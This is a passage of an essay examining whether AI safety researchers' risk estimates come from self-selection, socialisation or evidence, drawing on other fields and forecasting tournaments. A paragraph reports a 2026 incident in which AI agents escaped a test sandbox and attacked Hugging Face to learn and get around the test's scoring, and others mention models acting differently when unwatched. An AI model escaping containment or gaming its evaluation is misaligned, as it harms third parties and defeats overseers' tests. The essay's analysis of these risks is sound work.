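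An invented example shows how such records separate the two influences. Suppose 60% of economics students donate in their first semester and 54% in their third year, compared with 70% and 67% of other students. The 10-point gap on arrival can't come from teaching. The economics students' rate then falls by 6 points and the other students' rate by 3, so studying economics accounts for at most about 3 points of the final 13-point gap. Statisticians call this comparison a difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the economics lectures, and it works only if researchers follow the same students or know who dropped out.

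In *Does Economics Make You Selfish?* (2021), Daniele Girardi and colleagues measured students' generosity in experimental games and their beliefs about other people's selfishness before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses. They compared the changes with those of students who took no such course. The courses differed in content, so the team could also check whether a more conventional syllabus had a stronger effect. None of the courses had a discernible effect on students' selfishness or on their beliefs about other people's. The courses may have made students somewhat less opposed to very restrictive immigration policies, but had little other effect on their politics.

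These studies suggest that selfish economics students were mostly selfish before they enrolled, though the Cornell classes leave some doubt. But a term of microeconomics is much less exposure than ten years in a research group whose members share a mission. Generosity also isn't a factual belief. A student can't discover in a lecture that she was wrong about how generous she is, whereas a safety researcher can discover that an AI behaves worse than she expected.

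Researchers could use the same method in AI safety. Suppose the training programme MATS asked every applicant to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before deciding whom to admit, and asked them all again two years later. Accepted and narrowly rejected applicants would have started out about equally worried, so if estimates rose more among the accepted group, the difference would come from the programme and the work that followed, not from selection. An outsider would still need to find out whether the accepted applicants had learned something or just adopted the pessimism of the people around them.

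### Parapsychology

The psychologist Susan Blackmore had a vivid out-of-body experience as an Oxford student in 1970. It convinced her that telepathy and similar powers might be real, and she decided to prove this to closed-minded scientists. She took a doctorate in parapsychology and spent years testing people for extrasensory perception, the supposed ability to gain information without the known senses. Her experiments kept producing chance results, and she became a sceptic and eventually gave up the field. She tells this story in *In Search of the Light* (1996).

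Selection at entry can't explain Blackmore's final opinion, because it would have produced the opposite one. If a researcher enters a field 90% confident in a belief and leaves 5% confident, her odds have fallen by a factor of 171. An outsider can learn from that change even if he thinks 90% was a foolish starting point. People who move against their original belief are therefore unusually good witnesses, but they are also unusually visible. A parapsychologist who believed in ESP in 1970 and still does has no conversion to write about, so the public hears more about Blackmore than about those who kept believing.

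Her departure also made the remaining parapsychologists look more convinced on average. Some believers explained her results by suggesting that an experimenter's doubts can suppress psychic effects. If this were true, only believers could get positive results, and no sceptic could check them. A field that accepts this explanation protects its members' opinions from almost anything they might find. Someone could protect a belief in AI catastrophe in the same way by saying, after every calm year, that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions, although researchers can at least test existing models for concealment.

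Many academics outside parapsychology have been sympathetic to ESP. Mahlon Wagner and Mary Monnet (1979) surveyed more than 1,100 American college professors and found that 55% of natural scientists, 66% of social scientists other than psychologists, and 77% of those in the arts, humanities and education considered ESP an established fact or a likely possibility. Only 34% of psychologists agreed. Another 34% of psychologists called ESP impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors. James McClenon (1982) found 29% support among a more senior group of American scientists.

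Psychologists may have been the most sceptical because they knew how easily experiments on people go wrong, or because they were embarrassed by a disreputable field close to their own, as machine-learning researchers once were by alignment. We can't tell which from the poll, but it does show that people judging a field from outside should ask which informed outsiders disagree with it. If the dispute is about the design of psychology experiments, a psychologist's objection to ESP counts for more than a physicist's sympathy for it.

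Parapsychologists can at least run decisive experiments. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, most with positive results. In one, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after the guess. They found erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,115 participants in ten laboratories, using a procedure that believers and sceptics had agreed on beforehand. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

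Agreeing on the procedure was a clever way to deal with self-selection, because neither camp could later blame the other's design and it no longer mattered who had believed at the start.

### Climate science

Agreement that people are warming the planet rises with expertise. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009) asked 3,146 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, and 82% said yes. Among climate specialists who published mainly on climate, 75 of 77 said yes. Agreement was lowest among economic geologists, at 47%, and meteorologists, at 64%. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) later found 91% agreement among earth scientists overall and complete agreement among the most published climate experts.

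On its own, this slope resembles the one in philosophy of religion. A student who worries about the planet has a reason to study climate, and an economic geologist may work for an oil company. From the polls alone, no one could rule out that climate scientists held their beliefs before they entered the field.

Early climate researchers like Svante Arrhenius can't have entered the field because they feared a climate catastrophe, which answers part of the charge of self-selection. When Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, there was no environmental movement to recruit him, and he thought a warmer climate might be pleasant for people in cold countries.

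Successful predictions further weaken the self-selection objection. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. Later measurements found a warming surface and a cooling stratosphere, as the carbon dioxide explanation requires. Activists taking the same measurements would have got the same result, provided they read their instruments honestly.

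Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 climate model projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the team corrected for modellers' wrong guesses about future emissions. Modellers can't have fitted a 1970s projection to temperatures from the 2000s, so selection among the people who made it can't explain its success.

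The physicist Richard Muller worried that the teams behind earlier temperature records had chosen their weather stations badly, that some stations were unreliable, and that growing cities had warmed nearby instruments. He started a project at Berkeley to redo the record, partly funded by a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who had paid for much opposition to climate policy. Muller's team used far more stations than earlier groups and designed its own statistical methods to address his concerns.

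Berkeley Earth's temperature curve closely matched the existing ones. In 2012 Muller called himself a converted sceptic in the *New York Times* and wrote that land temperatures had risen by about 1.5°C in 250 years, with people almost entirely responsible. Some critics said he had never been much of a sceptic, and climate scientists pointed out that he had confirmed what they already knew. That confirmation is useful to an outsider because Muller distrusted the earlier teams and had a donor who would have welcomed a different answer, yet he looked for their mistakes and got the same result.

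Muller's study didn't persuade everyone. The blogger Anthony Watts had promised to accept whatever Muller found, then rejected the findings. A good check can't guarantee agreement, but it gives outsiders evidence to consider besides who believes what.

### Where AI safety fits

Critics of AI safety tend to compare it to a religion, while its defenders prefer to compare it to climate science. Both comparisons assume an answer to whether the specialists are right. Applying the same four questions to other fields gives results that are less convenient for either side.

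Many people in AI safety, like many in philosophy of religion, held their views before they entered the field, but the gap between insiders and outsiders is much smaller in AI safety. At least half of the attendees at the Summit on Existential Security put the risk at 25% or more, compared with 26% of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. If selection explained the whole gap, people with such high estimates would need to be only about three times as likely as others to join the field, compared with 17 times for theists in philosophy of religion. The figure of three is rough because the two AI surveys asked different questions. Selection can more easily explain a smaller gap, but a smaller gap also means that the specialists' opinion is less unusual.

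Informed outsiders give lower estimates than the specialists, but most don't dismiss the danger. The median among published AI researchers is 10%, compared with the specialists' 25%. In practice, 10% is closer to 25% than to zero, since an engineer would close a bridge that had a 10% chance of collapsing.

AI safety differs from climate science most in how thoroughly its claims can be checked. Forecasts with specific dates and tests of current models can check only parts of the case for expecting catastrophe. AI safety today could be like climate science before most of the measurements came in, or like parapsychology before the large replications, and a poll of its members would look much the same either way.

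| Field and belief | What entrants believed | How views changed afterwards | Do informed outsiders agree? | Has the world checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion: God exists | Probably theists in most cases | Philosophers in general barely moved between 2009 and 2020; some specialists converted | No: 17% of other philosophers who took a side in 2020, against 78% of specialists | No |
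| Astrobiology: life exists beyond Earth | Unknown, though interest in the subject suggests belief | Unknown; most rejected the K2-18b claim | Yes: 88.4%, against 86.6% of astrobiologists | Not yet |
| Economics: students are more selfish | Zurich's economics students already gave less often before their first lecture | Little or no change in Zurich and in Girardi's study; some in the Cornell classes | Not applicable, since the studies measure behaviour | Yes, with real donations and lost envelopes, though results conflict |
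| Parapsychology: ESP is real | Blackmore believed; no baseline for the field | Blackmore became a sceptic and left | Divided in 1979: 34% of psychologists and 55% of natural scientists thought it at least likely | Yes: the large 2023 replication found chance results |
| Climate science: people are warming the planet | Some later entrants were probably worried; Arrhenius was not | Muller, an outside critic, changed his mind after redoing the measurements | Mostly: 82% of earth scientists in 2009 and 91% in the later survey | Yes: temperature records, stratospheric cooling and old projections |
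| AI safety: AI may cause a catastrophe | Many were already worried, though recent entrants have more varied motives | Individual accounts, but no before-and-after study with a comparison group like those in economics | Partly: median of 10% among AI researchers, against 25% at the Summit | Only in part: tests of current models and dated forecasts, but not extinction itself |

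## Individual histories: how views change after people enter or leave

If selection at entry explained all of AI safety researchers' pessimism, each researcher would have arrived with a high estimate of the risk and would still hold it. If they had learned from their work, their estimates would move after particular results, sometimes downwards, and they could name those results. Socialisation would pull newcomers towards their own team's average, so a worried recruit would become less worried after joining a less worried team. If less worried researchers were more likely to leave, the field's average estimate would rise over the years without any individual's estimate rising.

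Outsiders can check these predictions only against people who have stated their views more than once. Most researchers never publish an estimate, and those who publish several tend to be prominent people who like writing about their own reasoning.

### Three researchers with dated estimates

When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read *Superintelligence*, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and in 2019 joined Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%. About a year later he had raised it to more than 10%.

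His first doubts about the 5% came from reflection rather than an experiment. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2070, so his figure implied a risk of only about 8% if it did exist (5 ÷ 65). He realised that he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. The division is easy to check, but the expected fear is a prediction about his own feelings, and years among people who worry about AI may have influenced it.

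Carlsmith's later reasons are easier to examine. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. Spending much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan for alignment he could think of had made him more pessimistic. The plan needs either luck or help from AIs that fall short of superintelligence. Those AIs would have to make very fast scientific progress while their work became increasingly hard for people to check, and some of them might be working against us. His increased pessimism looks like an expertise effect, because he can say which steps worry him and a critic can dispute them.

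Carlsmith was going to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical employee there, so socialisation should lower his estimate of the risk. He had published his views before he arrived, which gives outsiders a baseline. But he declined to promise that he would never move towards his colleagues' views, since they might persuade him for good reasons. If he is less worried in 2028, outsiders will have trouble telling whether good reasons or socialisation changed his mind.

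Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, moved much further. In a 2023 forum comment he gave a p(doom) above 80% and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. His odds had risen from about 1:4 to at least 4:1, a factor of about 16. An outsider at 2% who multiplied her odds by 16 would reach about 25%. She should hesitate to do so, because Hendrycks pointed to the race between AI developers, which she has probably followed in the news and may already have taken into account. He also gave the 20% figure from memory, so it may not match what he believed at the time.

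Paul Christiano's risk estimates cover different time periods, so the differences between them can easily look like a change of mind. Chivers notes that he co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, long before the subject was fashionable. In 2023 he put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%, a figure that Longterm Wiki also records. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated 9 September 2026, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

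These numbers are compatible. Someone who gives a takeover a 22% chance overall can also give it a 15% chance in the next three years if he now expects powerful AI soon, even if he thinks AI is no more dangerous than before. Christiano's reasons were partly about timing. He thought companies might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that superintelligence could follow quickly. He also cited recent incidents as evidence that AI agents trained to collect reward may undermine human control, which is a reason to think AI is more dangerous whenever it arrives.

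In November, Christiano said that an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A news report by Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reduced this to a single figure. The remark alone doesn't prove that his estimate had changed, because his earlier figure of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio (2.5 times against 4 times). It probably had changed, since Constantin lists hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month among the things that changed Christiano's view. But Christiano had warned in September that his numbers did not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

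### When a predictable change is a bad sign

All three became more worried, at least about the near future. A sceptic might say that if researchers reliably become more worried, they should have been more worried to begin with. People often express this as the rule that a rational person can't predict which way new evidence will move her.

Carlsmith argues that the rule is wrong as stated. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper. You should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise to 100%, but you can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will drop to zero. The unlikely large fall exactly balances the likely small rise. The direction of the change can be predictable, but the average of the possible changes, weighted by probability, has to be zero.

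Some calm people should expect to become more worried. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so a mile ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably survivable is in a similar position, and her estimate of the risk should rise gradually as the AI gets closer.

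A forecaster should give at most a 1 in x chance that their probability will ever become x times as large. Hendrycks, starting from 20% in 2021, should have given himself at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%. One such jump is no cause for suspicion. But if a hundred researchers with separate evidence all started at 20%, we should expect no more than about 25 of them ever to reach 80%, and 60 would suggest that something other than evidence was moving them.

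Researchers share evidence, so one surprisingly good model can alarm all of them in the same week. A single jump in pessimism across the field is therefore weak evidence of bias. A rise after every new model would be harder to explain without bias, because people who had learned from the earlier rises would have allowed for the next one. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the new ones, he reacted instinctively as if their abilities were a surprise.

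If you expect to become more afraid later, whether you should be more afraid now depends on what will cause the change. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he gives the example of a person with a flying phobia who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate to match before she boards. A student who expects a safety job to raise her estimate of AI risk could reason the same way. She should raise it now if she expects the experiments to change her mind, but not if she expects lunches with colleagues to do so.

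Carlsmith also remembers overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for worrying about AI but only theoretical arguments for not worrying. Experiments can only raise such a person's estimate of the risk, so an outsider should learn little from its rise. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. A professor who dismisses AI risk until eminent colleagues worry about it should already have given some weight to the chance that they would.

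### A researcher who rejected his own arguments

Alex Turner did his doctorate on why AI might seek power. In 2021 he and his colleagues published theorems showing that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open, which often means gaining power. Safety researchers cited the theorems as mathematical support for the old worry that AI would seek power. Turner came to regret this, because the theorems are about optimal agents and little follows from them about trained networks.

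In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward, the score developers use in training, shapes a network's habits without necessarily becoming what the network pursues. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he rejected a well-known argument that training will probably produce a scheming AI because so many possible schemers would do well in training. He didn't conclude that AI was safe, and he kept working on alignment.

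Selection at entry can't explain why Turner abandoned these arguments, and pressure from the wider field would have encouraged him to keep them. A few close collaborators shared his views, though, so a smaller group may have influenced him. His history is also about arguments, and an outsider can't turn it into a factor by which to adjust her own odds.

A later incident counts somewhat against Turner's claim about reward. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smartmania reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them and to get around it. Turner had allowed that a trained AI might come to pursue its score, and the incident makes that look more likely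 than it did in 2022.

### Late converts

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio went into AI for reasons other than fear of it. They had worked on neural networks for decades and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that copies of a digital model can share what each has learned almost at once, while people have to explain things to each other. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

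Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years, but he began to take them seriously only because of ChatGPT. In 2023 he described how hard it is for a researcher to accept that his life's work might be harmful. Like the parapsychologist Susan Blackmore, he came to a conclusion he had not wanted to reach, so his change of mind is better evidence than the same opinion from someone who was worried from early on.

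An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in AI gives a similar account in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher had expected language models to mature into a limited and obviously harmless technology, as earlier kinds of AI had. Their main worry now is that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people can no longer test how the models behave when they think nobody is watching. But the researcher had always believed that some computations could lead humanity to ruin, and so was open to the idea before becoming worried about language models.

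Famous converts are a selected sample, as in philosophy of religion. Suppose that, out of 200 eminent AI researchers, five become much more worried in a given year and five become much less worried, all for poor reasons. If reporters write about all five of the newly worried and only one of the newly calm, the public will think experts are becoming more worried overall when they aren't.

The timing of public statements can mislead in the same way. Two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine experts. His announcement probably prompted people who were already worried to say so, and treating them as new converts would mean counting opinions they already held as new evidence.

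Choosing people without regard to their opinions gives a fairer count than listing those who became worried. The 2018 Turing Award went to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio later became worried about extinction, while LeCun, who knows the technology as well as they do, still dismisses the danger. However, three people are a very small sample, and writers may favour this example partly because the three disagree.

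### Staying and leaving

According to Smartmania, Palisade Research has recorded 22 interviews with AI company insiders and published 12 so far. Smartmania also reports that Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon. Palisade admits that its sample, drawn from its own contacts, is not representative. Viewers also can't tell whether the people in the ten unpublished interviews are less worried than those in the published ones.

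The interviews are more informative about why people stay or go. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. He says that probably nobody would control a superintelligence. A company's safety team may therefore lose both people who come to think the danger is small and people who think it is large but can't reduce it from the inside. Those who remain would mostly think it is serious and manageable.

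Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. This is sensible advice, but viewers can't tell from it which way to correct. Her salary could give her a reason to play down the danger or to make her employer's product sound powerful. The interviews mainly record what people think now, so Nanda's estimate of at least 10% doesn't show whether he has become more or less worried since he joined.

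In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky described how departures can make a group more extreme. Physicists cool a trapped gas by letting its most energetic atoms escape, which leaves the rest with a lower average energy. Yudkowsky applied the idea to a 1950s sect that had predicted a great flood. When the flood didn't come, the members who stayed became more fervent, partly, he suggested, because those with the most doubts had left.

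He added that doubters restrain the other members. Once they leave, nobody argues with the most committed members, and those who remain may become more extreme. Selective exit then leads to socialisation, and individuals' estimates do not stay stable as predicted. An outsider who saw both the average and the individual estimates rise might attribute the change to new evidence, when the actual cause was the departure of the two people who used to object.

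AI safety and its neighbouring organisations lose some of their less worried people. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and has taken money from safety-minded donors, to found Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. But newcomers can easily outweigh the effect of such departures on the average view. Suppose a field has 1,000 people whose risk estimates average 20%, and 50 members who average 5% leave. The average rises to 20.8%. If 300 newcomers who average 12% then join, it falls to 18.7%. Selective exit therefore explains pessimism better in an old organisation that rarely hires than in a field where applications to one training programme have grown twentyfold in three years.

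### Following applicants for years

All these histories come from people who chose to tell them, often after the event. A training programme such as MATS could collect better ones by applying the economists' before-and-after method to applicants it narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. Every year, it would ask all of them, including those who had left the field, how likely they thought a precisely defined catastrophe was by a fixed date.

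Suppose 100 people just above the cut-off for admission and 100 just below it both start with an average estimate of 15%. Three years later, the narrowly accepted average 24% and the narrowly rejected 18%. New models and other public events presumably account for the 3 points that both groups gained, and admission presumably accounts for the accepted group's other 6. If 20 of the accepted people had left the field and averaged 6%, a survey of the 80 who stayed would give 28.5%. To avoid this error, the programme would have to track down the leavers, who may have little interest in responding.

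The 6-point difference between accepted and rejected applicants also understates how much working in the field changes people's estimates, because some rejected applicants enter the field anyway. If 80 of every 100 accepted applicants and 40 of every 100 rejected applicants spent the three years in AI safety, admission changed the careers of only 40 people in every 100. Dividing 6 points by 0.4 gives an average effect of 15 points on those people. This assumes that admission affects estimates only through people's careers, which is doubtful if the course itself is persuasive.

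Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary so widely that chance could obscure the result. If they typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, the averages of two groups of 100 would often differ by 3 points by chance alone. The programme would probably have to combine several years' applicants.

Even a perfect version of this study could not show how much of the 15 points came from evidence. Admission gives people both experiments to run and worried colleagues, and many rejected applicants get neither. Randomly assigning accepted people to calm or worried mentors would not fully separate the effect of evidence from social influence, because a worried mentor may also choose different experiments and show her students different results.

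It might help more to have both groups predict the results of AI experiments that nobody has run yet. If the accepted applicants had gained real understanding, and not just picked up their colleagues' mood, they should predict better than the rejected applicants. A good score would show that they had learned something about today's models, but they could still be wrong about the chance of extinction.

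## Trials: people asked to study the arguments who had not chosen the field

An organiser who pays people to study the case for AI risk can count everyone who started, including those who dismissed it within the first hour. A poll of AI safety researchers misses those people because they never joined the field. A trial therefore weakens the selection effect in Trammell's account of who keeps reading. It also records what each person believed beforehand, so an outsider can see how much the arguments changed people's views.

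An ideal trial would give half of a random group the best arguments on both sides and the other half something unrelated to read. The organisers would question everyone before the reading, straight afterwards and a year later, including those who dropped out, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection.

Even this trial would measure only how persuasive the arguments are, since a bad argument can persuade people who are assigned to study it. The trials that researchers have run also lacked a control group. But their participants had not made AI safety their career, and spent between an hour and several months considering the arguments.

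### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters. To find experts, the institute wrote to existential risk organisations, university departments and research labs, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and picked the applicants with the most expertise. It recruited 32 AI specialists, and specialists in biological, nuclear, climate and general long-run risks.

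The experts were thus self-selected, much like those in the surveys. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11%. The superforecasters had also volunteered, but they had earned their reputations on other subjects, so they were closer to being outsiders.

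Participants went through four stages, working alone and in teams, and the institute gave prizes for written reasoning that helped others forecast better. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports a median of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance to a lesser disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

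Experts from all the fields together put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, reported those figures in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He later recalled them as the estimates for AI alone, which were lower.

The two groups argued for months. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) described the convergence in their views as minimal. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

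Several participants doubted that the exchange was much of a test. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, said the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and that he never got many of his fellow superforecasters to look closely at his reasons for thinking recent AI progress was more than hype. Another participant said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member thought existential risk was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when many were tired of it.

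Participants also received other people's estimates along with the arguments. The background material on AI risk listed seven, and four of them were exactly 5%. An unsure expert could settle near that figure without working through the reasoning behind it.

The organisers had no way to score forecasts about 2100, so they scored each forecaster on how well they predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, much as Bensinger had overestimated his colleagues' pessimism. The superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, partly because they are a fairly small social group and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

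Drop-out was much higher among experts (51%) than among superforecasters (19%). A specialist with a full-time job has less reason to finish a tournament than someone who forecasts for pleasure, unless she thinks the subject very important. If the less worried experts were more likely to quit, the experts' median is too high even as a measure of the experts who signed up. Drop-out can explain much less about the superforecasters, since four in five stayed and their median was well below 1%.

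The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the institute summarised the results, the tournament's forecast for the cost of the largest training run by 2024 had already proved too low.

### Specialists in other dangers

AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did, but they were evidently not the only specialists who were far more worried about their own subject than generalists were. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074%, though this ratio is rough because there were only about a dozen nuclear specialists.

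The winner's curse could explain these ratios, but so could specialists understanding their own danger better than anyone else. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger says that people's beliefs about different risks were also correlated in the tournament, which fits the winner's curse less well. Someone who had overestimated one danger by chance would have no reason to worry more than average about the others. Karger suggests that some people may think the world is more fragile than others do. Effective altruism could also produce this correlation, since it introduces its members to several of these dangers at once.

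An outsider who trusts nuclear specialists when their estimate is seven times the generalists' can't dismiss AI specialists merely because their estimate shows the same gap. If she discounts both groups, she should discount them by roughly the same factor unless she has some other reason to treat the two fields differently.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to grasp them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute examined this in a second project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

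The institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

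They estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was strictly defined as human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the population stays below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes permanent control but keeps billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Outside events contributed to even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

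Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so Alexander's explanation looks weaker here than it did for the tournament. Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. Nobody has tested this, but 80 hours raised the median sceptic's estimate by only 0.02 percentage points, and there is little reason to expect another 80 to have a much larger effect.

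Scholars who collaborate with their opponents rarely give up their theories, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the forecasters' stubbornness. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports that, when 29 scholars from 13 such projects were asked whether beliefs had changed on either side, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The sample left out everyone who had abandoned a collaboration, so the true rate of persuasion may be lower. Many of those scholars could also run an experiment together, which the 22 forecasters could not do for human extinction.

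### Where the two sides part

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the population or making most lives miserable. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

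Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every last person would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

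These differences came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, but sceptics wanted demonstrations.

The institute asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar body, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if this happened, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it didn't happen. They therefore thought the test would almost certainly leave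 their estimate nearly unchanged. On average, the institute expected that learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between the two camps.

A separate review shows more exactly where superforecasters stop agreeing with the argument. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters assess Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The reviewers, some of whom had expertise in AI, first wrote assessments alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and made their last forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Carlsmith, gives their median probability for each step beside his own estimate. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true.

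| Step in the argument | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that only looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
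| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, which are that advanced AI would be feasible, tempting to build and hard to make safe. Their probabilities for these steps multiply to 42%, and Carlsmith's to 21%. But for the last three steps, Carlsmith's multiply to about 25% and theirs to 0.5%. Even if the first three steps held, the superforecasters put the chance of a takeover at only about 1%.

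The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most on the fifth step. If they had accepted his 40% and kept all their other answers, their product would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%. This matters for how an outsider should treat expertise, because the fifth step depends on whether governments and companies would notice a dangerous system and stop it. That is partly a question about politics, which superforecasters have studied too, although a researcher who has spent years training models may know much more than they do about whether alignment is difficult. Neither group has seen people try to contain a machine more capable than themselves.

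The product, 0.2%, is also only a fifth of the 1% that the superforecasters gave for the whole argument. Breaking an argument into many steps can push an estimate down, because people may forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have come true. The reviewers' survey included a question about this problem, which some call the multiple-stage fallacy. For a longer period, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrived by 2070, and a 40% chance that it would arrive by then. Those two answers alone imply a risk of at least 2.4%.

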